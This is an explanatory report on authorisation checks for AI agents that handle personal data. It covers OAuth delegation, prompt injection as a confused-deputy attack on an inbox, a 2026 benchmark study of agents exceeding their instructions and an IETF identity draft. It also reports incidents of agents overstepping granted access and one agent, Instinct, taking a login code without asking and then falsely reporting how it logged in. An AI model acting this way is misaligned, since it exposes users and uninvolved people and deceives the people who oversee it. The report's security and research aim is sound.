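# Authorisation and justification checks for autonomous software agents that access personal data

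## What is checked when a software agent asks for personal data

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps, such as reading files or calling online services, with little or no human input at each step. People and organisations use agents for tasks such as sorting an inbox, booking a trip or filing an expense claim. Many of these tasks involve personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Often another party, such as a hospital or an email provider, holds the data and has to decide whether to release them. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with such decisions. It is much older than software agents, and most of its vocabulary applies to them, but some of its assumptions do not.

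Developers created 177,436 tools (functions that an agent can call) in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources. A growing share of these tools take actions.

### One appointment, four questions

Suppose a patient asks an agent to move her appointment with a heart specialist to another week. The agent needs her calendar to find a free afternoon, and one referral letter because the clinic requires the referral's number and date before it changes a booking. The agent requests both, but it also requests her full medical history, which includes some twenty years of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results.

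The patient is the user, the person the agent acts for. She is also the data subject, the person the data describe. The user and the data subject are often different people. Her calendar, for example, names colleagues she is due to meet, who have asked the agent for nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, use the term "data subject" only for such outsiders, and want any evidence of authorisation to show whose authority permits access to their data. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The hospital that stores the letter and the history is a data holder, and so is the company that runs the calendar.

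When the request for the history arrives, the hospital can ask four things about it:

1. Which agent is asking?
2. For whom is it acting?
3. What may it reach?
4. What is the access for?

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, for instance by checking that the sender holds a particular secret key. After authenticating an agent, the hospital still does not know whether the agent may act for this patient.

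That depends on delegation, in which a user grants an agent part of her own authority and both remain identifiable. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues on the internet standards track, distinguishes delegation from impersonation, in which a program receives the user's rights and the services it contacts cannot tell it from her. If an agent impersonating the patient opened her history at three in the morning, the hospital's log would show that she had opened it herself. With delegation, the log would show an agent acting on her behalf, because the credential can identify both of them.

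Authorisation is the decision whether a party requesting data may do what it asks. Web services usually handle this with OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines version 2.0 as an alternative to users giving their passwords to outside applications. Sharing a password gave an application far more access than it needed. The user could not limit how long that access lasted, or revoke it for one application without revoking it for all of them. Under OAuth, the application asks the user for permission. The user logs in at a server that the data holder trusts and approves the request, and the server issues the application an access token, a verifiable credential that shows what the user has granted. The application presents the token to the data holder, which checks it and releases the data. The token's scope is the label that names the permitted kind of access, such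 as reading a calendar. Hardt gives the example of a printing service that fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning the user's password.

The reason for access can be described broadly, as a purpose, or narrowly, as a task. A purpose is a general use of data, such as treatment or billing, and European data-protection law has a rule about it. A task is the specific thing the user has asked the agent to do now. An agent asked to change a date does not need a medical history for that task, even though the history serves the purpose of treatment.

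A request can therefore pass the checks on identity, delegation and reach, and still fail the check on the task. Suppose the patient connected the agent to the hospital in spring for help with a repeat prescription, and approved a scope called "records.read", which covers every document in her file. In autumn the agent presents its token and requests the history. The hospital verifies the agent, confirms that it acts for the patient, and finds the history within the scope. Each check has worked as intended, but the hospital sends twenty years of records to a program that needed a number and a date. Surapani and colleagues write that an ordinary scope such as "files.read" does not encode the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, or an expiry when the task is complete.

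A token limited to the referral letter would have stopped the request. But whoever writes that token has to know that rebooking requires only that letter, so they must decide what the task needs in advance and write it into the scope. This can work for a single well-understood errand, and Surapani and colleagues point to an extension of OAuth that replaces the bare label with structured details of a transaction. It is harder when nobody knows at the start which documents the errand will require.

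Reach also includes what the agent does with a file after opening it. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) follow an agent that prepares a report from stored records. They find separate decisions at each boundary: reading the records, sharing a draft with a second agent, passing the contents to a hosted service for processing, and sending the result to an outside recipient. Permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. The rebooking agent might send the referral letter to a language model on another company's servers just to extract the referral number, which is itself a disclosure. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority for a task under stated conditions, from an approval, in which the user or a designated reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or widens the grant.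 The patient's click in spring was a grant, and nobody has asked her to approve the release of her history in autumn.

### Why agents strain older access control

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out design principles that engineers still cite. Least privilege means every program and every user works with no more authority than the job requires. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door where a guard checks whether something the visitor holds matches something the guard knows.

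A reference monitor is a component outside the agent that every request must pass through and that the agent cannot alter. A simple hardware version sat between a computer's processor and its memory. A register held the lowest address that a program could use and the number of locations it could use beyond that address. The hardware checked every memory reference against these two values, which an ordinary program could not change. For an agent, the monitor would typically sit between the language model and the services that the agent calls. Surapani and colleagues' working rule is that a model's decision to call a tool is a proposal, and the system around the model must still decide whether to authorise the call.

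Access is easier to check for conventional software. A booking program makes only the calls that its developer wrote: it reads the free slots, reads the referral number and posts the new date. A reviewer can list these calls before the program runs and grant only the access they need. A reviewer cannot list an agent's calls in advance, because the agent receives a goal in ordinary language and its language model chooses each call based on what the earlier calls returned. Zhou and Zhang write that conventional systems have call graphs "fixed in code", whereas an agent's control flow is determined at run time by text that mixes instructions with observations. An agent may learn only halfway through a booking that the clinic requires a referral letter, and another clinic might also require a list of current medicines.

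Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody can tell from the code what a job requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be predictable when an organisation deploys it, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The comment period ran from February to April 2026. NIST now provides a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further comments on a rolling basis. The project starts with agents inside a single enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so a patient's own agent requesting data from a hospital probably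 falls outside its first round.

*SoK* (2025), a systematisation of research on trust and authorisation in agents, goes further and equates predicting whether an agent will take a given sensitive action with the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. The same limit applies to ordinary programs in general, and administrators still grant them permissions, so it does not by itself rule out granting permissions to agents. The practical difference is that somebody could read the booking program beforehand and see what it would call, but cannot do the same for an agent. A reference monitor only has to judge the current request, not predict what the agent will eventually do, and for that it needs information about the request's purpose.

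An agent's request for consent can also come long after the user's instruction. Chen and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who tells her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant checks her calendar and the weather, compares parks, and on Tuesday afternoon needs permission to book one. Alice then sees a prompt listing scopes such as "parks.book" and "calendar.write". The prompt does not show Monday's instruction, and she can only grant or deny the request. She cannot ask which park it is for or whether there is a fee. OAuth's designers assumed that the user had just started the transaction herself and remembered why. According to the draft, no standard mechanism carries the justification for a request from the agent to the user. The patient would be in the same position if she saw a prompt for "records.read" a day after asking for a new appointment.

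An agent can also wrongly follow text in a document, message or web page as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. While looking for the clinic's address in the patient's inbox, the agent might open a message in which a stranger claims that the clinic cannot confirm a new date without the complete medical history and gives an address for sending it. If the agent complies, the request that reaches the hospital still comes from the right agent, on behalf of the right patient, and within the approved scope.

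Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of language models. The stranger has no right to the history, but an agent that follows his instructions uses the patient's authority to do so. This is a version of what security researchers call the confused deputy problem. An inbox creates this risk because the agent needs permission to read it, but anyone with the address can use it to send the agent instructions.

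Forbidding the agent to read untrusted text could prevent it from finishing the errand, because the clinic's real website may state which documents a patient must supply. Zhou and Zhang instead separate informing a decision from granting authority. The website can inform the agent that the clinic wants a referral number, but it cannot approve the release of anything. To enforce this separation, the system has to record the provenance of each value in a request, meaning whether it came from the user, a tool or the model.

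### Where the justification comes from

To check what an access is for, the data holder has to compare the request with a justification, which is the reason offered for the access. The justification can come from the user, an independent record or the agent.

The user's request is the patient's own instruction, "Move my appointment with the heart specialist to a week when I am free." She gave it before the agent read anything, so no message in the inbox can have influenced it, provided that the system keeps her original words rather than the agent's summary. The request also gives little detail. She did not mention a referral letter, and quite possibly did not know that the clinic would want one, so a person or a system has to infer that the errand requires the letter but not the history.

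An independent record is one that a person or system other than the agent created, such as a support ticket in an office or an entry in the clinic's booking system with the patient's name, a date and a referral number. Many tasks have no such record. When there is a booking entry, the hospital can look it up without asking the agent, and confirm that there is an appointment to move and that a referral exists. The entry may be out of date, though, and it will rarely show how much of the medical file the agent needs for the task.

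The agent might write, "Full history required so that the clinic can assess urgency before offering a later date." This is the most specific of the justifications, and often the only one that refers to this document at this moment, because the agent made the plan that called for the document after the patient spoke. It may be true, since some clinics might want to know how ill a patient is before they postpone her appointment. But the same process produced both the request and the justification, so if the stranger's message prompted the agent to ask for the history, it could have prompted the justification as well.

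Concern about where a reason originates predates language models. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about administrators who could give themselves access to anything beneath them in a hierarchy, and looked at how other institutions restrain such power. A police officer needs a warrant before a search, and a savings-bank manager can authorise a withdrawal without the passbook only after advertising its loss in the newspaper. They discussed a "prescript", a rule that must be satisfied before access goes ahead. It might log the change, delay it by a day, or hold it until a second person attempts the same change or a designated party sends a signal. The aim was for "some independent judgment" to moderate the use of authority. They had people in mind, and conceded that the idea had not been developed very far in computer systems.

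Justifications from different sources can look alike to a data holder. "The patient is rebooking a cardiology appointment" could be a paraphrase of the patient's instruction, the result of a search in the booking system, or a sentence the language model has just composed. Chen and colleagues imagine filling a gap in OAuth with a verifiable "context object" that the agent passes along with its request. Their sample text is "This is for the picnic you requested on Monday". Alice would read the same words whether they came from a stored copy of her instruction or from the agent.

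## Agents that exceeded what they were granted: incidents and benchmarks of 2026

Consumer agents came into wide use in the second half of 2026, and users soon began reporting that agents had accessed or disclosed data without being asked to. In most of these cases, the agent held a valid grant of some kind. The exception is an agent that opened government files nobody had given it access to.

### A login code in a connected inbox

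Instinct, made by the San Francisco start-up Spear Street Technology, is a personal assistant that people instruct by text message. According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, it connects to a user's email, messages and calendars and can draw on audio, location and screen data. Business Insider reported a case in which Instinct took a one-time login code from a user's connected inbox without asking, then gave a false account of how it had logged in.

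When a website sends a one-time code to someone's phone or inbox during login, it treats the correct code as a sign that the account's owner is present. Once an agent can read the inbox too, the code no longer distinguishes the owner from the agent. *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent*, a post by the bot detection company Fingerprint, describes a routine that keeps the user involved. Instinct enters the user's credentials and, if the website requires a code, texts the user to ask for it. The user can then decline, which they could not do if the agent read the code straight from the inbox.

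The website and the email provider each made a decision with incomplete information. The website mistook the agent for the user, because the credentials and the code both pointed to the user. The email provider had a grant on file to read mail, which covers login codes as well as newsletters. Neither system checked whether the user wanted the agent to open that message for that task. Connecting the inbox had, in effect, extended the agent's access to any account that sends its login codes there. The agent also falsely reported what it had done, so the user had to find out from another source.

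Most websites also cannot identify Instinct as the agent making a request because, Fingerprint reports, it does not sign its traffic as automated and presents itself as a human visitor. In September 2026 an investor asked it to get him a table at a popular New York restaurant that takes bookings through the app Resy. CNN, as Fingerprint cites it, reported that Instinct contacted Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day". When the investor next tried to log in himself, he found his account deactivated, though Resy later reinstated it. Because Instinct had impersonated the investor instead of identifying itself as his delegate, Resy could see only a customer behaving strangely and acted against him.

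Revoking an application's OAuth token stops it from fetching new data but does not delete copies it has already made, so withdrawing access can achieve less than a user expects. The AI Incident Database, a public register of reported failures of AI systems, has an entry from August 2026 about Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company. Three hours after she disconnected the agent Instinct from her Google account, it summarised some of her emails, which it had copied for later searching. The last stored email reportedly predated the disconnection, so the episode does not show that Instinct still had access to her account. Because copies can remain, a reviewer who tried several of these products for Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* advises users who leave to wipe the agent's memory as well as disconnect their accounts.

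Approval prompts also have gaps. Annica Benning, a communications professional interviewed in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, had returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct to suggest alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the shop confirmed the order anyway. Her explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the developers tied the check to the payment method, although she cared about the purchase itself.

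### Muse, and permissions that outlast their reason

Meta released its agent Muse in September 2026. In one case Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer, and Meta traced the disclosure to permissions granted at setup.

A seller may have good reason to give an agent their address, for example to arrange a collection, but still want it kept private until a sale to a particular person is definite. A permission granted at setup, before there are any buyers, can settle whether the agent may use the address at all, which is a question of reach, but not whether a particular buyer should have it yet, which depends on the task. In the Muse case, the setup permission was apparently used to decide both.

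Mint reports that Shane Mac, a chief executive in Nashville, had a similar problem with Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXAI. He kept two of them. One, which he named "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and the other was linked to his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. An employee alerted him to a Slack message that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring bills. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names. It had kept to its read-only access at the bank, but that permission did not restrict where it could send the balances after reading them, which Zhou and Zhang treat as a separate decision.

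On 18 November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta staff complained about Muse. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging service. She had not knowingly given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse's permission to read push notifications was switched on by default on Android phones. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the receiving phone decrypts it to show a preview, which an app with access to notifications can read. Reuters tried to reproduce the access with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, and the tests indicated that it was still possible.

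The sister is a data subject who had given no one any permission, and she probably chose Signal for its privacy. A default setting, rather than the employee, determined what the agent could reach.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That is hard to reconcile with the colleague's account, unless accepting a default during setup counts as an explicit grant. Other employees wrote that Muse had sent them bank balances that were not theirs. Roberts said that many of the suspected mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had invented, and that Meta had already dealt with them. If the balances were real, Muse had disclosed other people's financial data, but Reuters could not establish whether they were, and the employees who received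 them had no way to tell.

Muse has a separate monitor, a second agent called Sentinel. When Muse launched, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that Sentinel halts high-risk actions, such as transferring money, completing a purchase or sending an email, and asks the user to confirm them. Reading a notification is not one of these actions, and a monitor that checks only outgoing actions will not detect an agent collecting information it has no use for.

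### Files that nobody had granted

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. It had no grant at all.

This separates the case from those of Instinct and Muse, where someone had connected an account or accepted a permission and the agent took the grant further than the person intended. A narrower scope, a clearer consent screen or a shorter expiry might have helped in those cases, but not at the portal, where there was no grant to restrict. The agent also could not have given a satisfactory answer about whom it was acting for, because whatever its task, neither OpenAI nor anyone else who instructed it had passed on authority over those files. The portal should have refused the request at the first or second question, before anyone needed to consider its purpose, but it did not.

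### AuthorizationBench

Incident reports don't show how often agents exceed their permissions. Two dozen complaints about an app with more than ten million downloads could mean that overstepping is rare, or that few people notice it. Two research groups have measured the rate in simulated environments, where they can record every action.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. The researchers turned each case into a task that an agent can carry out with simulated services, then created 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The benchmark has 286 tasks in ten domains, including 26 tasks in healthcare.

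Each task has what Zhang and colleagues call an authorization contract, which consists of the user's instruction, a list of criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that lie outside the instruction. A run is complete if it meets at least one criterion. It is a violation if it contains at least one of the listed actions, whether or not it causes harm. The violation rate is the share of all runs that are violations. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply there from the user's account, with sensitive code in it, and then reports the correct fix has both completed the task and committed a violation.

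In the simulated environment, the forbidden action is technically possible, but the agent can finish the task without it. Another language model plays the user and responds only when the agent contacts it. The simulated user approves proposals that fall within the task, refuses the listed violations and answers questions without volunteering what is off limits.

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran each model in three harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools and standing instructions and runs it step by step. In each harness, they tested the model at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before acting. Each combination of model, harness and effort level attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs.

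The agents' overall violation rate was 19.2%. Among individual combinations of model, effort level and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The harness made a difference for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had a rate of about 14% in two harnesses and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Violations occurred in 19.1% of completed runs, and the published totals imply a similar share of unfinished runs, so completing a task was a poor indicator of whether the agent had stayed within it. In one unfinished run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

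More reasoning did not help overall. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. For individual pairings of model and harness, the change ranged from a 5.9 percentage point fall to a 5.6 point rise, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The kind of pressure made a clearer difference. Zhang and colleagues list fourteen kinds, of which only two are malicious. One is planted text containing an instruction to take a forbidden action, and the other is a forged document that leads the agent to overestimate its own authority. The other twelve are ordinary features of delegated work. For example, an instruction may be vague about where to stop, an old instruction may still seem to apply, the permitted route may take more steps than the forbidden one, or someone without authority may present an extra step as considerate.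 Another of the twelve is a standing setting that conflicts with the current instruction, which closely resembles the problem with Muse and the seller's address.

Zhang and colleagues built 87 pairs of tasks that shared a setting and stakes but differed in whether the pressure was malicious. Agents committed violations in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection, and all four models had a higher rate under ordinary pressure. Developers have put considerable effort into making models resist prompt injection, which might explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this. An agent that resists malicious instructions can still exceed its authorisation because an extra step looked helpful.

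The agents were only slightly less likely, if at all, to take a forbidden action when it could cause harm. In 91 pairs that differed in whether the action would directly harm safety or privacy, they took it 17.9% of the time when it would and 20.8% of the time when it would not, a gap that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash took the forbidden action significantly less often when it would cause harm.

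Agents that asked the simulated user a question before finishing had a violation rate of 14.0%, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association held after adjustment for model, harness, effort and domain. The simulated user makes asking unusually effective, because it always replies, knows exactly which actions the contract forbids, and never approves one of them out of impatience. The result therefore may not mean that agents should ask more often, and Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats the association as causal. The models also differed widely in how often they asked, from 8.3% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

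### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) covers cases that involve no attacker. The term "authorization drift" describes an agent widening its own access in pursuit of the user's goal without anyone telling it to. In the opening example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer. The agent already has the customer's contact record, which is sufficient, but it also looks up the private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft.

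They define the boundary of a task as a set of four limits, B = (D, T, S, H): the data the agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may act. A run counts as drifting if at least one action crosses a limit, and the drift rate is the share of runs that drift.

The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains. Each has a permitted route that takes some effort and several unauthorised shortcuts, usually six. The lure is background information in the result of a permitted call. For example, an agent summarising a quarterly report for the marketing team might come across a mention of an upcoming board meeting about marketing budgets, with no instruction attached. One agent in the study ignored the mention and sent the summary the user wanted. Another also produced the summary, but it opened the confidential board minutes and put next quarter's budget plans into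 the email.

Cao and colleagues tested thirteen models. Results for seven of them, called directly without a planning framework, appear below.

| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs that drifted | Runs that completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
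| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Llama-4-Maverick's low drift rate is not evidence of restraint, because the model did little and so had few chances to overstep. Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model with middling ability, did best on the measure in the last column.

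Most of the tasks could be completed without drifting. Cao and colleagues gave eight of the models four attempts each at the tasks, and for 86% of the tasks at least one attempt succeeded without drifting. For only 35 tasks, about 5%, every successful attempt drifted. One such success in up to 32 attempts is a low bar, but on average about a third of the attempts at a task succeeded without drifting. When the researchers compared individual runs and allowed for model family and domain, successful runs were barely more likely to have drifted than unsuccessful ones.

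That also helps to reconcile the two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and violation across their 24 combinations, but three of their four models completed about 95% of tasks, so there was little variation in ability to correlate with violations. The capable models in the drift benchmark show a similar pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B complete almost the same share of tasks, but their drift rates differ by 17 percentage points. The larger model drifts less, so size does not explain the gap in any simple way.

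The most common failure was collecting too much data, which tended to happen between about 20% and 50% of the way through a run. Agents exceeded the scope or duration of a task mostly in the second half. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting early information-gathering and checking later whether the task is already complete. For the three models that drifted most, a task that caused drift at least once did so in about 85% of attempts, so rerunning an agent is a poor way to check whether its first access was necessary.

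Cao and colleagues tested planning frameworks, with one model call to write a plan and others to carry it out. In three of the four models tested, planning reduced drift but also made the runs that did not drift less likely to complete the task. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, while the completion rate among runs that did not drift fell from 94% to 23%. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, drifted more and completed fewer tasks.

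Cao and colleagues also had a language model match the shortcuts to data-protection and cybersecurity rules in the European Union, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. For all thirteen models, the most frequent match was the European requirement to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Cao and colleagues caution that a match does not establish a breach of the law.

### From benchmark rates to deployed agents

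Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test that depends on giving the agent an opportunity to overstep, and say that the 19.2% and 57.1% figures do not estimate how often deployed agents do so. The tasks were selected for producing drift. Two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B, tried each draft task eight times, and the automatic check accepted it only if at least two attempts drifted. Otherwise another model revised the task and the trial began again, for up to three rounds, after which a person reviewed it. Almost nine in ten of the final tasks were revised at least once. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the highest drift rate of all the models tested, possibly because it helped to select the tasks.

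AuthorizationBench is closer to real events because its original 44 tasks come from documented cases. However, these include only cases that somebody noticed and published in English, and the mix of pressures in the benchmark results from the researchers' design, so it does not show how often each pressure arises in an office or a household. Runs lasted at most five minutes or 35 steps. Agents such as Instinct and Muse keep an inbox connected for months, which gives time for failures that could not occur in such a run, for example using a permission after the reason for it has lapsed.

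Both benchmarks could also miss violations, because each counts only the actions on its list. An agent that finds an unforeseen way to overstep gets a clean score, which probably favours the most capable models.

Deployed agents also usually run behind some kind of control, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately left access controls out of their environment to measure what agents do when nothing stops them. Their rate is therefore closer to the share of tasks in which a control would need to block something. That is arguably the more useful figure for a data holder. If agents attempt something outside their instructions even once in twenty tasks, a hospital that relies on the agent's restraint will release records it should have kept.

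The scores in both studies also depend on language models, though at different points. In AuthorizationBench, a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, uses the record of each run to label whether the agent completed the task and whether it committed a violation. For tasks involving files, it also receives the output of ordinary programs that compare the files before and after the run. A person who labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's labels agreed with it on completion in all 100 and on violations in 97. That is reassuring, but with a sample of 100 the true rate of disagreement on violations could be as high as about 8%, which matters when some of the models differ by only a few points.

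The drift benchmark uses a judge model, Qwen3-235B, only to decide whether the agent completed the task. A deterministic rule detects drift by checking whether a call's name and details match an entry on the task's list of violations. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote these lists, so what counts as a violation still depends on a model's judgement. One person audited 20 of the 648 tasks and found all of the shortcuts well designed, but only 14 of the 20 tasks had a permitted route that met the audit's standard, and only 12 passed on every count.

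Some of the boundaries are debatable. In one task of the drift benchmark, a user asks for a scheduling poll and adds that the follow-up should suit the team's "usual communication style". One conscientious assistant might take that as a reason to read the team's earlier messages, while another might consider that intrusive. In a comparable AuthorizationBench case, a performer asks an agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The software agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer counted these additions as a violation because the user had specified only dates, but the judge model accepted them as context.

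## Proving which agent is asking, and for whom: the IETF draft on agent authentication

Resy deactivated an investor's account because it could not tell his agent from him. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could prove which agent it is and for whom it acts. It is an Internet-Draft by engineers at six companies, including OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. The draft combines widely used standards, such as OAuth, with several that the IETF has not finished, and adds no new protocol.

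Version 03 (6 July 2026) of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the last under its old name. By September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, so the requirements in version 03 are not final.

### An identifier, a key and a signature

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that other programs need to recognise. The identity belongs to this program and not to the language model, which is a separate component the program uses. This makes sense because one model can serve many agents, and the hospital needs to know which agent is calling.

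Each agent has exactly one identifier, a string that looks like a web address. The format comes from the working group's architecture, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments). Many organisations already use a version of it called SPIFFE, in which the patient's agent might have the identifier `spiffe://assistant.example/rebooking-agent`. Here `assistant.example` names a trust domain, roughly the set of systems that one organisation runs, and `rebooking-agent` names the agent within it. The identifier has to stay the same for the life of the identity, because permissions and logs refer to it.

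Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential, a signed document that ties the identifier to a public key. The agent signs with the matching private key, and others check its signatures with the public key. A thief who copies only the credential cannot make those signatures. Every credential must have an expiry time, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend a short one, so that a thief who also gets the private key can use the credential only briefly. An operator can often shut out an agent simply by not renewing its credential. One permitted format is a bearer credential, which has no associated key and works for whoever presents it, so its short life is the main protection.

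Before issuing a credential, the issuing system checks the agent and the environment it runs in. It might confirm that the software is an unaltered release, that it runs on the expected server, or that a security chip attests to the hardware. The results can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier goes into it and how long it lasts. The system assesses the agent again at each renewal. Kasselman and colleagues prescribe no particular check, so two agents with equally valid credentials may have passed very different checks. The checks also don't cover what the agent has read. An agent that has just followed the stranger's message about the complete medical history would still pass, because it runs the same code on the same server.

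When the agent contacts a service, it proves that it holds the private key. One way to do this is mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates and prove that they hold their keys as the connection opens. However, a proxy or load balancer between the agent and the hospital often ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one of its own. When that happens, the records service has no direct proof from the agent.

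The agent can instead sign its messages, and the signature remains valid when they pass through a proxy. It either signs parts of the web request, such as the method and a digest of the content, or attaches a short signed statement called a proof token. A proof token contains the intended recipient's name, an expiry time, a unique number and a digest of the agent's credential. If someone records a request and resends it, the hospital can recognise the repeated number, and any other service that receives it can see that the recipient's name doesn't match. Both protections depend on the recipient checking these details, since nothing ties a signed message to the connection that delivered it.

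### How the patient delegates

So far the hospital knows which agent is calling but has no evidence that the patient sent it. To get that evidence, Kasselman and colleagues use OAuth's authorisation code grant. The patient logs in at the hospital's authorisation server, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the access. The server then sends a code to the agent through her browser, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token.

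The agent authenticates with its own credential when it redeems the code. The server therefore has separate proof of the patient's identity and the agent's, and someone who intercepts the code as it passes through the browser cannot redeem it without the agent's key.

The access token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "patient-48213",
  "client_id": "spiffe://assistant.example/rebooking-agent",
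  "aud": "https://records.hospital.example",
  "scope": "referrals.read",
  "exp": 1796911800
}
```

A real token would also name the server that issued it and carry that server's signature, which the hospital has to verify before it relies on any of the fields.

| Field | Content | What the records service checks |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The user | Whose authority the request draws on, and whether this person may see the file |
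| client_id | The agent | Whether it accepts this agent for this kind of request |
| aud | The service for which the server issued the token | That it is the service named, so that a token for the calendar does not open medical records |
| scope | The permitted kind of access | That the requested operation falls within it |
| exp | The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | That the time has not passed (here, 14:10 UTC on 10 December 2026) |

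The data holder must take both the user and the agent into account. For example, the hospital could let the patient read her whole file when she logs in herself, but let her agent read only letters.

No field identifies the data subject. This does no harm when a patient rebooks her own appointment, because "sub" identifies her and she is also the data subject. If a daughter sends her agent to move her father's appointment, "sub" identifies the daughter, and the hospital has to check its own records to find out whether she may see his referral letter.

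A token is also personal data, since it can reveal that someone is a patient at a particular hospital. Where this matters, Kasselman and colleagues prefer opaque tokens, which mean nothing to anyone who reads them. The records service sends the opaque token to the authorisation server, which returns the token's fields.

If the patient had given the agent her hospital password instead, it would have been impersonating her, with all her rights. A long-lived API key, a string that a service issues to a program once and may accept for years, has related weaknesses. Anyone who copies the key can use it, it does not identify the agent, and operators find it hard to replace. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Passwords do, however, work on sites that have never set up delegation for agents, which probably explains why Instinct enters its users' login details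 into websites.

### When one service calls another

The clinic's booking tool may need to fetch the referral letter from a separate archive. It could forward the agent's token, but every service that handles a token is another place from which someone can steal it, and Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding. They turn to token exchange, the specification by Jones and colleagues that distinguishes delegation from impersonation. The booking tool goes back to the authorisation server, presents the token it received together with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token addressed to the archive. The server can record this handover in a field named "act", short for actor:

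```json
{
  "sub": "patient-48213",
  "aud": "https://archive.hospital.example",
  "scope": "referrals.read",
  "exp": 1796911800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://clinic.example/booking-tool",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://assistant.example/rebooking-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

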